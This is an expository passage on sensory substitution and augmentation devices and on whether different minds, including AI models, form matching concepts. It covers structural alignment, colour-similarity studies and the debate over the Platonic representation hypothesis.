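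Other detectors work live but have other limitations. A heterodyne detector subtracts a frequency that the user chooses. Tuned to 50 kilohertz, it turns a steady 52-kilohertz call into a 2-kilohertz whistle. But if it passes on only sounds within 5 kilohertz of its setting, it catches 1.25 milliseconds of the 5-millisecond sweep, and the user hears a click. A frequency-division detector counts the incoming waves and outputs one for every ten. This preserves the ratios between frequencies, but the simplest versions discard loudness and cannot follow a call and its echo when the two overlap. Users therefore need to know what they want to find out before choosing a detector.

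### Pictures on the back

In *Vision substitution by tactile image projection* (1969), the American neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues described a machine that turned a television picture into touch, both to help blind people and to study how the brain handles incoming signals. Giving one sense's information to another is called sensory substitution.

*Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970) reports what people could do with a device that turned a camera's picture into vibrations on their backs. The user sat in a dental chair with 400 small vibrators in its back, set 12 millimetres apart in a 20-by-20 grid. Each vibrated when its part of the picture was bright. The user could turn the camera on its tripod and zoom in. The team tested 25 people born blind, five who had lost their sight later in childhood, and more than 50 sighted people wearing blindfolds.

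The most important result is that users recognised shapes faster and more accurately when they moved the camera themselves. They had to say whether a shape was a circle, a square or a triangle. With the camera fixed and nobody correcting their mistakes, they were still close to guessing after 60 trials. With correction, their accuracy reached 60% after 54 trials, and they took about six seconds to answer. When they also moved the camera, they got every answer right in the third block of 18 trials, each within a second. The last two conditions involved the same amount of practice, so the movement probably made the difference.

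Users described feelings on their backs when the camera was fixed, but objects in front of them when they moved it themselves. White and colleagues suggest that people attribute a signal to a stable outside world when it changes in step with their own movements, and that this link may be both necessary and sufficient. The results support necessity better than sufficiency, because the experiments did not rule out that other conditions are also needed, such as knowing that there was a camera in the room.

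Movement mattered less for some tasks once users had practised. Six experienced blind users judged whether stripes were vertical or horizontal, while six sighted people looked at the same coarse pattern on a screen. Neither group moved the camera much, and together they made one mistake in 480 trials. Judging which way a checkerboard tilted was harder. The blind users scanned it every time and were right in 83% of trials, taking an average of 8.4 seconds. The sighted group were right in 97% of trials, taking an average of 2.8 seconds.

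Seven people born blind spent more than 40 hours in the chair and learned about 25 objects, including a cup and a telephone. They could take 15 minutes to identify a new object, but by its fifth appearance they often needed less than ten seconds. They could also describe objects arranged on a table, even when one partly hid another. One of them, a psychologist, had taught students for years that things look bigger as they come closer, but he had a sudden insight when he felt this happen on his back. He already knew the fact, so what he gained was closer to what Mary gains when she leaves her room.

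### Pictures in sound, and echoes without a machine

Other engineers sent pictures to the ear. One was Peter Meijer of Philips Research Laboratories in the Netherlands, whom Bach-y-Rita had inspired, according to Discover (1993). Meijer's system, the vOICe, scans a picture from left to right about once a second. Horizontal position becomes timing, height becomes pitch and brightness becomes loudness, so a bright line that climbs to the right sounds like a rising tone. A ball that crosses the room in half a second can be gone before the scan reaches it. Still, trained users who were born blind have identified letters and everyday objects with the system.

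Some blind people detect objects without a device by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. The American Daniel Kish has ridden a bicycle this way. Human clicks contain lower frequencies than most bat calls, so the echoes reveal less about small objects, but the clicker hears them live and with both ears. Lore Thaler of Durham University and her colleagues asked experienced echolocators to detect a disc at different angles. They clicked more often and more loudly when the disc was to the side or behind them. Like bats, they were controlling the signal, which someone listening to a slowed recording cannot do.

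Thaler's group later taught echolocation to 12 blind and 14 sighted people over ten weeks, and both groups improved, so the skill requires neither blindness nor a lifetime of practice. Three months later, ten of the 12 blind participants said it had made them more independent and improved their wellbeing. Nagel suggested that blind people who use echoes might be better able than others to imagine a bat's sonar. That suggestion therefore applies to anyone willing to train, though they would still be using human hearing.

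### Would a newly sighted person recognise a cube?

These devices work because more than one sense can convey shape. In 1688 the Irish philosopher William Molyneux asked John Locke whether someone born blind, who had learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch, could tell which was which just by looking if they gained sight. The answer would help show whether sight and touch share an idea of space from the start or people have to learn the connection.

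Doctors in rich countries usually treat curable blindness in infancy, so few people are suitable for testing the question. Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and their colleagues found five patients, aged 8 to 17, through an Indian project that combines eye surgery with research, and published the results in 2011. Four had been born with dense cataracts and one with clouded corneas, and none could make out shapes before surgery.

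Within two days of the operation, each of them examined a large toy-like block and then chose the same block from a pair. They averaged 98% correct when they felt all the blocks, and 92% when they saw them all. When they felt the first block and then had to recognise it by sight, they averaged 58%, and no individual did reliably better than guessing.

The researchers were able to retest three of them, with new blocks and no training in between. According to Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See*, the children could now recognise by sight, about 80% of the time, what they had touched. Two of them took the second test five and seven days after the first, and the third took it almost five months later, so the evidence for improvement within days comes from two children.

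The philosophical answer is less certain than it seems from the numbers. A child might match two views of a block by its outline without yet seeing it as a solid object, so the failure could come from immature sight rather than a missing link between sight and touch. Held's team doubted that the later improvement came from better three-dimensional vision, which usually takes months to develop. They thought the children had learned to match simpler features that they could both see and feel, such as corners and curves. The neurologist Alvaro Pascual-Leone told the news service ScienceNOW, according to Discover, that the children were "not starting from zero", and he thought the change was too fast for major rewiring in the brain.

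The result is encouraging in one way for someone with a new device. A short time using both senses to explore the same world was apparently enough for the children to recognise a familiar shape through an unfamiliar sense, although shared structure alone was not.

### A sense of north

Humans already perceive shape, but they do not perceive magnetic north. The feelSpace belt, which researchers at the University of Osnabrück developed, indicates it with a compass and a ring of vibrators. The vibrator facing north is always buzzing, so when the wearer turns left, the buzz moves to the right around the waist.

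König, Schumann and colleagues (2016), in *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies*, had nine people wear the belt during all their waking hours for seven weeks. Five others went without a belt, and both groups did the same outdoor training for about an hour and a half a day. Eight of the nine wearers reported a new sense of space, and none of the others did. The wearers described a change in how they perceived the location of things, not a feeling of the earth's magnetic field. To them, objects had a compass direction as one of their features, and many found that their mental map had grown. Sighted wearers in earlier studies also spoke of a strong feeling of "never getting lost again", according to *Impact of a Vibrotactile Belt on Emotionally Challenging Everyday Situations*.

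The measurements are less impressive than these reports. Wearers had more REM sleep on the first night of training, which König and colleagues take as a sign that they were learning a skill, and scans showed changes in brain areas for movement and navigation. But the belt gave no statistically significant benefit when wearers had to return to a starting point. With nine wearers, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. The wearers also knew that the researchers were interested in how they experienced space, and had weekly interviews about it.

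A later experiment in virtual reality found clearer benefits. *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation* reports that trained wearers learned more about compass directions and the layout of a virtual environment, and to a lesser degree about routes, although individuals differed widely. So the belt can teach people something useful as well as make them feel better oriented.

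### Infrared lenses and a colour nobody had seen

Two results from 2025 show the difference between gaining new information and having a new kind of experience. In the first, a team at the University of Science and Technology of China made contact lenses with tiny particles that absorb near-infrared light and emit visible light. Wearers could see an infrared lamp flashing and tell which direction the light came from. They did better with their eyes closed, because infrared light passes through the eyelids more easily than visible light. In one version of the lenses, infrared light at 808 nanometres appeared green, at 980 blue and at 1,532 red.

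People wearing the lenses could see infrared light, which is normally invisible to humans, but it appeared to them in ordinary colours. Someone who sees green through the lenses therefore cannot tell from the colour alone whether the light was green or infrared. The particles in the lenses also scatter light so close to the eye that the picture is coarse.

By contrast, the second result gave people a new colour experience, as Jackson imagined for Fred's colleagues, but no information about their surroundings. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and their colleagues used a laser to stimulate almost only the medium-wave cones in a small patch of the retina. Ordinary light cannot do this, because any wavelength that excites these cones also excites others. Five people saw a blue-green so saturated that they had to add white light to it to match it with any normal colour. The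 researchers called the colour "olo", and probably no one had ever seen it before.

Researchers can also bypass the sense organs and send a signal straight to the brain. *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*, a review from January 2026, describes rats that learned to detect infrared through electrical pulses to the brain area that handles touch. The pulse frequency changed more when the infrared was stronger. The rats' normal sense of touch continued to work alongside the new one.

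### Do users perceive anything new?

A person who reads a thermometer knows that it is cold outside without feeling the cold. Users of sensory substitution devices might likewise feel a buzz or hear a tone and infer what caused it, only faster, much as a fluent reader goes from letters to meaning. The philosopher Ophelia Deroy and the psychologist Malika Auvray developed this comparison with reading. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Sensory Substitution and Augmentation* describes their model, in which new cognitive skills build on existing sensory pathways, and reports that the philosopher Jennifer Corns disputes it. The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen holds a related view that instruments never widen observation and only produce new things, such as images on screens, for our unaided senses to observe.

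Several findings support the comparison with reading. Users of the dental chair could still feel the vibrations on their backs, and did whenever the camera stopped moving. Bach-y-Rita later reported that some blind users were disappointed when they examined the faces of people they loved, because the images stirred no emotion. The belt's wearers perceived space differently but did not sense magnetism, and in 2016 they showed no reliable advantage in finding their way home.

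However, some users of the chair ducked when the zoom lever suddenly enlarged the image. People don't duck when they read that a ball is flying towards them. The grid also had a gap down the middle, at least twice as wide as the other spaces, yet a stripe moving across it seemed to move smoothly. If users had been working out the stripe's position from where they felt it on their skin, they should have noticed a jump.

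Illusions are useful evidence here because careful inference should avoid them. When people lift two boxes of the same weight, the smaller one usually feels heavier. Gavin Buckingham and colleagues had people lift boxes by a string, so that they could not feel the size. Blind people who did not echolocate did not experience the illusion. Blind echolocators who had clicked at the boxes did, though less strongly than sighted people who had looked at them. The size they detected by echo affected how heavy the boxes felt, much as visible size does.

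*Sensory augmentation* describes a more direct test. Blindfolded volunteers sat in a motorised chair and heard a sound that appeared to come from the north. The researchers then altered the sound so that when the chair turned 180 degrees, the sound moved as if the chair had turned 90 degrees for some people and 360 for others. After this training, people misjudged how far the chair had turned even when the sound was off. If they had only been inferring their rotation from the sound, the errors should have stopped when the sound did, so the signal had apparently changed their sense of rotation itself.

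Nardini, Scheller and colleagues (2024) regard integrating a new signal into adult perception as a significant challenge, and propose a framework for measuring how far it has succeeded. One common test looks at precision. Suppose someone's judgements of distance are typically off by 10 centimetres with sight alone, and by 10 with a new sound alone. If the errors are independent and the brain weighs both signals together, the typical error should fall:

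*σ = √(1 / (1/10² + 1/10²)) ≈ 7.1 centimetres*

Someone who used only one signal at a time would stay at 10. In 2018 James Negen, Nardini and colleagues trained adults for about two hours on an echo-like sound that indicated distance. Their judgements became more precise with both signals than with the better one alone. This shows that people can combine a new signal with an old one. It is weaker evidence that they perceive the new signal, because a person could also average two estimates deliberately.

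Brain scans provide only limited evidence. Blind echolocators use parts of the visual cortex when they listen to echoes, but in people born blind that cortex also becomes active during language tasks. Testimony is limited too. Two women who lost their sight as adults have said that the vOICe gives them something like vision, but both could remember seeing, so the sounds may call up visual images that a person born blind would not have.

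The objection is right about beginners, and probably about some tasks however skilled the user is. But it is hard to defend for the ducking, the misjudged weights and the altered sense of rotation. With practice, people can evidently learn to perceive objects or directions through an added signal. None of this evidence suggests that they experience what another creature does, and the belt's wearers are no closer to knowing what a migrating bird's magnetic sense is like, if it is like anything.

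### Why a converted signal has to leave things out

A conversion also has to fit within the capacity of the sense that receives it. Engineers measure information in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The following figures are rough, and those for devices are upper limits, because users take in less than a device sends.

| Channel | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|
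| One human eye to the brain | 10 million |
| A bat recorder taking 384,000 samples a second, at 16 bits each | 6 million |
| Meijer's system: 64 × 64 points in 16 shades, once a second | 16,000 |
| The dental chair: 400 on-off points, if each changes ten times a second | 4,000 |
| Human speech | 39 |

A black-and-white camera image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 shades, contains about 2.5 million bits. The chair could show 400 of them at a time, or about one in 6,000. More training cannot recover the rest, because the device never sends it. The hardware has been slow to improve. In 1993 Discover described Bach-y-Rita's new touch tablet for computer graphics, which had 384 electrodes, and warned that its image might still be too fuzzy.

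The person receiving the data may be the tighter limit. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argued in 2025 that people's senses gather about a billion bits a second, while deliberate behaviour, such as typing or playing a game, uses only about ten. Their figure for behaviour doesn't measure everything a person perceives, but it suggests that sending more data will not by itself convey more knowledge.

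A signal can be very small and still useful. The belt in König and colleagues' study indicated north with one of 30 vibrators, a choice that takes about five bits. It worked as well as it did because north stays fixed while the wearer moves, and because someone had already decided that direction was worth knowing. A belt that pointed to the nearest moth would need no more bits, but it would be more useful to a bat than to a person.

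Scientists make the same kind of decision before they turn data into sound, a process called sonification. In 2015 LIGO, the project whose physicists Collins studied, first detected gravitational waves, which no human sense can register. The signal rose from 35 to 250 hertz, a range that people can hear, in about a fifth of a second. But the raw recording was mostly noise from the ground and the equipment, so physicists had to filter out the frequencies where they expected noise to drown out the waves before anyone could hear the chirp. They also published a version shifted up by 400 hertz, which is easier to hear on small loudspeakers. The original rises by nearly three octaves, but the shifted version, which runs from 435 to 650 hertz, rises only about as much as the tune does between the first and second words of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". Someone who heard only the shifted version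 would greatly underestimate how much the signal's pitch rose.

In the dental chair, the engineers decided to convey brightness but not shades, so a dark cup on a dark table could disappear. Users controlled the rest by turning the camera and zooming in, and could look again when something puzzled them. A device that selects more of the information for its user, such as an app that photographs a room and says "cup", is quicker to learn, but the user can't notice a crack in the cup if the software leaves it out. Similarly, when a program finds something in a medical image that doctors cannot see and reports only "disease" or "no disease", doctors can act on the answer but don't gain a new way of looking at the image.

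## Do different minds in the same world form matching concepts?

The dental chair and the compass belt conveyed only the information their designers thought worth including. Translating between minds would be far easier if other minds had already picked out the same things we do, so that each of their concepts had a human counterpart. Some people expect this of any mind that lives in our world, and they first argued for it in the case of extraterrestrials.

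### Would aliens count?

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, argued that we could converse with aliens willing to cooperate because they would think in ways similar to ours. He gave two reasons and admitted that both were weak.

One reason different minds might form matching concepts is that every intelligence has limited space, time and materials, so it needs symbols for objects, causes and goals. A scene with 50 features, for example, has about a quadrillion possible subsets of features. A creature that never grouped features into objects would hardly ever meet the same subset twice, so it could not learn from experience.

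His other reason, which he called sparseness, is that when fairly simple processes produce similar results, they are usually the same process. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow once went through the first few thousand Turing machines, imaginary computers that each follow a short list of rules. Some stopped at once, many erased their input, and most got stuck in loops. All the others were in effect counting, because they repeatedly made a string of symbols longer by one. A mind that tries simple procedures first should therefore find counting long before it finds any alternative.

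Arithmetic is also hard to change in just one place. Suppose someone removes the number 4 and decides that 2 and 2 make 5. Then 5, 7 and 9 have to be even, and once arithmetic is consistent again, the person has only renamed the numbers.

A few thousand machines is a small sample, and which procedures come first depends on the notation used to write the rules. Still, there is a good case that different minds would develop counting. The case is weaker for more complicated ideas, as Minsky accepted. He thought his arguments might apply only to early stages of mental development, when beings still worry about survival and control of their surroundings.

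In *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science* (1987), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher holds that science comes from an interaction between nature and the investigators, so aliens who study the same world as us could choose different topics, formulate their results differently and use different concepts. In *Extraterrestrial Science*, he adds that their physical, biological and social make-up would affect their science so much that we should presume it to be as far out of our reach as the human science of the remote future.

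Swartz (2001), in *Beyond Experience*, gives examples of physicists describing the same world with different concepts. Most students learn that mass is a basic quantity in Newton's mechanics, but some nineteenth-century physicists defined it in terms of length, or of length and time. In the 1920s physicists produced two versions of quantum mechanics, one using the mathematics of waves and the other using tables of numbers called matrices. Swartz imagines two civilisations that have each invented a different one of these versions. He thinks neither would recognise a message from the other as mathematics.

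But physicists soon showed that the two versions were equivalent, so Swartz's civilisations could translate between them once they recognised them as versions of the same theory. The history of notation supports his view better. People counted for thousands of years before anyone wrote numbers with digits whose place shows their value, so people may take a long time to think of even an idea very close to counting. Swartz suspects that nobody else would have thought of Newton's mechanics if Newton had died as a child, but he says that he can't prove it.

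### Astronomers without eyes

The linguist Sheri Wells-Jensen, who is blind, noticed that writers on extraterrestrials kept assuming that any civilisation would be able to see. She told Scientific American, in *What Linguistics Can Tell Us about Talking to Aliens*, that such assumptions are dangerous because people don't know they are making them.

To test this idea, Sheri Wells-Jensen invented the Krikkits, a species without sight, and tried to work out how they could get from stone tools to a radio telescope. According to Dupont, in *BGSU scholar Sheri Wells-Jensen imagines a sightless civilization*, Wells-Jensen tried some of the steps herself. Her family would not let her build a smelter in the back yard, so she blew glass in a colleague's workshop, which convinced her that working metal would be no obstacle.

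Futurism describes a conference paper in which the Krikkits are otherwise identical to humans and live on an Earth-like planet with a large moon. They would learn of the moon and the stars only after discovering electricity and magnetism and building radar and radio. A picture message, such as the one astronomers sent from the Arecibo telescope in 1974, would mean nothing to them.

The Krikkits form the same concept of the moon as we do, as Minsky would expect, but the order of their discoveries and the form of their messages depend on their senses, as Rescher would expect. They are an easy case, since their brains and needs are human. Wells-Jensen also considers a creature with three hands, which might have words for left, right and a third direction that she calls "squirk". She thinks she could learn to use the word. She doesn't know whether languages get steadily harder as bodies become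 less like ours, or whether at some point a human brain can't understand them.

### Natural abstractions

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has proposed a more exact version of the optimistic view, called the natural abstraction hypothesis. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, yet a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, summarise nearly everything about them that affects things far away or much later. Wentworth conjectures that most of the world can be summarised this way, and that our everyday concepts are such summaries. If he is right, very different minds should arrive at roughly the same concepts.

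In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell prove a theorem about two agents that make the same predictions about the same observations but explain them with different hidden variables. One agent can be certain that its variable is computable from the other's if its own variable meets two conditions. First, once the variable is known, learning about one part of the world gives no further information about the other parts. Second, the variable can be worked out without observing every part.

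A bent coin that lands heads 70% of the time meets both conditions, at least approximately. Once someone knows the bias, earlier flips tell them nothing about later ones. Suppose one observer sees the first 500 of 1,000 flips and another sees the last 500. Each will estimate the bias with a typical error of:

*√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02*

Two observers who watch separate long runs of flips of the same biased coin will estimate its bias to within a few percentage points of each other. But they cannot both discover the result of flip 600 independently, because only one of them saw it and nothing else records it. The moon is more like the bias, because it leaves traces in light, radar echoes and tides, and a creature that misses one of these can detect the moon through another.

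The theorem gives conditions under which a concept will translate, but it doesn't establish how many concepts meet them. It also assumes that the two agents already make the same predictions about the same observations, and a bat and a human do not. Rescher could also reply that a summary is useful only to someone who cares about what it summarises.

Others expect AI systems to hold stranger concepts as they become more capable. In 2019 the researcher Evan Hubinger described a curve showing how easy models are to understand as they improve. He credited it to Chris Olah, a pioneer in studying the inner workings of neural networks. In this account, very simple models are easy to understand, somewhat better ones have confused concepts, and models near human level have crisp concepts that people recognise, but beyond that level the concepts become increasingly alien. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has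 long warned about the dangers of AI, thinks AI systems' concepts are probably alien already.

Some evidence suggests that networks use distinctions we lack. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made changes to photographs that people barely noticed but that caused a network to classify, for example, a dog as a cat. They then trained a new network on the altered photographs, using the labels that looked wrong to humans. The new network still became much better than chance at classifying unaltered photographs. The faint patterns that the first network classified as "cat" must therefore occur in real photographs of cats, even though no human uses them. This doesn't contradict Minsky, since such patterns are not simple, but it counts against the idea that we already have every useful concept.

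### How to match two minds without a dictionary

One way to look for shared concepts is structural alignment, which matches two sets of representations using only the pattern of similarities within each set. It measures how far each item lies from the others in its set, then looks for items in the second set with the same pattern of distances, without using any information about what the items are.

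A common version minimises a quantity called the Gromov-Wasserstein distance:

*GWD = min over Γ of Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ*

Here *Dᵢⱼ* is the distance between items *i* and *j* in the first mind, and *D′ₖₗ* is the distance between items *k* and *l* in the second. *Γᵢₖ* is how strongly a proposed matching pairs *i* with *k*, and these strengths must add up to the same total for every item. The sum runs over all combinations of *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. Whenever the matching pairs *i* with *k* and *j* with *l*, the formula squares the difference between the two distances. The best matching has the smallest total.

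Suppose a person has three concepts, A, B and C. The distance from A to B is 2, from B to C is 3, and from A to C is 4. A machine has X, Y and Z, with 2 between X and Y, 3 between Y and Z, and 4 between X and Z. There are six ways to pair them off one to one. Pairing A with X, B with Y and C with Z gives:

*(2 − 2)² + (3 − 3)² + (4 − 4)² = 0*

If A goes with Y and B with X instead, the total is:

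*(2 − 2)² + (3 − 4)² + (4 − 3)² = 2*

The other four pairings give 2, 6, 6 and 8. (The full formula counts each pair of items twice, which doubles these figures without changing their order.) Only one pairing fits perfectly, so we can tell from the distances alone that A corresponds to X.

Now suppose that all the distances are 3. All six pairings then give zero, so the distances don't determine which one is right, and more precise measurements wouldn't help. Nearly equal distances are also a problem. If the true distances are 3, 3.1 and 3.2 and the measurements are off by 0.2, the lowest total may well belong to a wrong pairing.

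### Symmetry and the inverted spectrum

The equidistant triangle is a small version of an old puzzle that philosophers call the inverted spectrum. John Locke wondered whether a violet might produce in one man's mind the same idea that a marigold produces in another's. Neither man would ever find out, because both would have learned to call marigolds yellow.

If hues formed a perfectly even ring, similarity judgments could never detect whether one person's hues were inverted relative to another's. Six evenly spaced hues can be matched to themselves in 12 ways that preserve every similarity, because the ring has six rotations, each with a mirror image. A person whose hues were flipped would still judge orange to be closer to red than to green.

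Minsky answered a similar worry, that what we both call green might look blue to one of us. He thought one of the two meanings would probably be far more complicated than the other, so both people would have built the simpler one. His argument is convincing for the concept "four" but less so for colours, because a flipped colour wheel is exactly as complicated as the original.

A better answer is that the space of human colours is lopsided. For example, the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so swapping them would change their distances from white and black. More irregularities like this would leave fewer possible inversions, and perhaps none.

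Two sets of concepts can match in only one way and still be about different things. Concepts of three towns that lie 2, 3 and 4 kilometres apart would match the concepts A, B and C perfectly, even if A, B and C were colours. Lee's alien sense raises the same problem for experience, because it shares the structure of human colour but might feel like smell.

### Matching colours without their names

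Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, tried the method on 93 colours. They asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of them probably red-green colour-blind, to rate online how different the two colours in a pair looked. Each person rated at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, too few to map all 93 colours, so the researchers pooled the ratings of 128 people at a time.

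The researchers worked out the distances for two such groups, removed the colour names and had a program search for the best matching. There are about 10¹⁴⁴ ways to pair off 93 colours, so the program couldn't try them all. It started from 200 different points and kept the result with the lowest total mismatch, which may not be the best possible. The researchers then used the names to check how often the program had matched a colour with itself. They repeated this for 20 random pairs of groups.

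| Groups compared | Right colour matched | Right colour in top three | Right colour in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The program found the right colour about half the time, and almost always came close, when both groups had the same kind of vision. When one group had typical vision and the other was colour-blind, it did barely better than guessing.

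The failure is surprising because the two kinds of vision look fairly similar in an ordinary comparison. In one pair of groups, the correlation between the colour distances for typical and colour-blind participants was 0.66. But a correlation assumes that one group's red corresponds to the other's. In simulations with correlations of about 0.7, Kawakita and colleagues found that matching ranged from nearly perfect to chance level. They think the matching failed here because reds and greens lie close together for the colour-blind groups, and this local difference disrupts the whole arrangement.

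They treat a successful match as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experience. They also conjecture that if two structures don't map exactly onto each other, the experiences must differ. That second claim needs care in practice, because even groups with typical vision matched on only half the colours, and much of that mismatch must be noise. The drop from 51% to 3.8% does point to a real difference.

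The study also can't compare one individual with another. Masafumi Oizumi, one of the researchers, stresses in the University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025) that they aligned only groups. The team estimates that comparing individuals would require each participant to make more than 4,000 judgments.

### A language model's colours

In an earlier paper, *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023), several of the same researchers compared people with two of OpenAI's language models. The models received only the codes that web designers use for colours, such as #FF0000 for pure red, and rated how different the colours in each pair were.

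The program used the pooled ratings of all 426 typical participants to match their colours with the models', and correctly matched 91.4% of GPT-4's colours and 11.8% of the older GPT-3.5's. It could not reliably match any of GPT-4's colours with those of the colour-blind participants. A version of GPT-4 given patches of colour did slightly worse than the one given colour codes.

GPT-4 might have got its answers from a standard formula for the difference between two colours. To test this, the researchers ran the matching program on distances from two such formulas. It matched only 4.3% and 5.4% of the colours, even though one formula's distances correlated with the human ratings almost as well as GPT-4's did (0.71 against 0.77).

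The gap between 91.4% and 51% does not show that people resemble GPT-4 more than they resemble each other, because averages over 426 people contain less noise than averages over 128, and the model rated every pair. The instructions began by mentioning that people had described pairs of colours, so the model may have been predicting what people would answer. People born blind learn from conversation that colours form a circle, and a model that has read far more than any person could easily have learned the rest of the pattern from text. The researchers add that the participants and most of the model's training text probably came from the same English-speaking culture, and that they could not examine GPT-4's internal vectors.

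### Plato's hypothesis and its critics

In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola of MIT proposed that this kind of agreement is general. Under their Platonic representation hypothesis, neural networks trained on different data for different purposes converge, as they improve, on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things, which in the hypothesis correspond to data such as pictures and text.

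Their main test used captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A vision model turned each picture into a vector, and a language model did the same for each caption. For each item, the researchers listed the ten nearest neighbours among the pictures and the ten nearest among the captions, then calculated the fraction that appeared in both lists. If a moth's two lists shared only a butterfly, a beetle and a flower, the overlap was 0.3. Better language models had more neighbours in common with vision models. The highest average overlap was only about 0.16, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance among 1,024 items. Huh and his colleagues left open whether 0.16 was a lot or a little.

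In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways such studies can overstate convergence. Larger models have longer vectors, and when vectors are long compared with the number of test items, some measures show similarity even between unrelated data. Larger models also have more layers. Researchers commonly compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, so having more layers gives more chances of a high score by luck.

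To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, repeated the analysis many times, and counted only the similarity above what the shuffled data produced. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The trend mostly disappeared for measures that use all the distances at once. For one of these, centred kernel alignment (CKA), the correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how close. They call this the Aristotelian version, after Plato's student.

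If they are right, two models might both put "moth" next to "butterfly" but place the pair at different distances from "invoice". That would make structural alignment harder, since the Gromov-Wasserstein method relies on such distances.

Other researchers soon disputed even this. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, compare several rival accounts and trace much of the conflict to the choice of measure:

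- One group, Koepke and colleagues, had found that the overlap between neighbours collapses in larger collections. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to scale. In a small collection, a moth's ten nearest neighbours may be assorted insects, whereas in a huge one they are ten almost identical moths, and agreeing on those is a much stricter test. When the number of neighbours grows with the collection, the overlap stays nearly stable.
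- Another group, in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), distinguishes relational structure from exact distances. It measured the shortest network of links that joins all the items, and found agreement across the whole collection. But about 88% of the links that two models shared simply joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local one.
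- The loss of the global trend may itself come from the way Gröger's team corrected for the best-scoring layer. In one family of language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction. They regard global convergence as an open question.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge the hypothesis until its supporters specify what would count as the same representation. If any stretching and rotating is allowed, two models can match almost trivially on a small sample, but if all distances have to be equal, models of different sizes will generally fail. This is a fair complaint. For translation, a natural standard is that the match has to be good enough to find the right counterpart for an item nobody has matched before.

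Models may also look alike because engineers build them alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion adjustable settings, and found that they were less similar after training than before it by one measure, CKA, which fell from 0.864 to 0.612. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to the models' shared design and the shared statistics of their data. Shared design is a less likely explanation for the agreement between pictures and captions, because pixels and words have so little in common before a model has learned anything.

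*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. "Overwhelming" seems right for neighbours, meaning the items that models represent as most similar to each other, but too strong for everything else about the representations.

### Translating vectors without paired texts

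The most practical demonstration is vec2vec, a program that translates between the vectors different models assign to whole passages of text. Rishi Jha, John X. Morris and colleagues at Cornell University introduced it in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025).

The program receives a large collection of vectors from each of two models. The collections come from different passages, so it never receives the same text in both forms. It learns to convert the first model's vectors into ones that are hard to tell from the second model's own. Converting a vector there and back must also return roughly the original, and vectors that were close together must stay close. The method uses the same logic as structural alignment, on a far larger scale.

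To check the results, the researchers gave both models the same new passages and compared the converted vectors with the real ones. In the best cases, the similarity was 0.92, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and the program matched more than 8,000 shuffled vectors with their counterparts. It did less well with CLIP, a model that learned from captioned pictures. The researchers also recovered some of the content of company emails from their vectors alone, which is a security problem for anyone who assumed such vectors were unreadable.

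This is translation in the full sense, because enough of the content survives to identify the right passage, and it was done without a dictionary. It has raised hopes of translating whale calls the same way. But the models on both sides had learned from human writing, and probably from much of the same text.

### A shared world or a shared source?

Almost all of this evidence is open to the same doubt. The models may form matching concepts because they learned about the same world, or because they all learned from people. Language models learn from what people write. Some of the vision models in these studies learned from captions, and others from categories that people had chosen. Even those trained without labels learned from photographs, and a photographer has already decided what is worth looking at and put it near the middle of the frame.

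Comparing models with brains doesn't settle whether different minds form matching concepts. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains and models both approximate the same reality, better models should also resemble brain activity more closely. But that resemblance might arise only because the models learned from text written by humans. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent agreement may also come from accidental correlations, which become more numerous as models grow.

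Some evidence suggests that matching concepts come from the world itself. In the 1960s, researchers found that many cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field had a program describe small patches of nature photographs using as few active elements as possible, and it learned edge detectors much like the cat's. The cat had not learned from human data, and people's choice of what to photograph can hardly explain why pictures of trees and rocks contain edges. The match is an example of sparseness in Minsky's sense. But an edge is a very simple idea, so the result gives little reason to expect that different minds would share concepts like "invoice".

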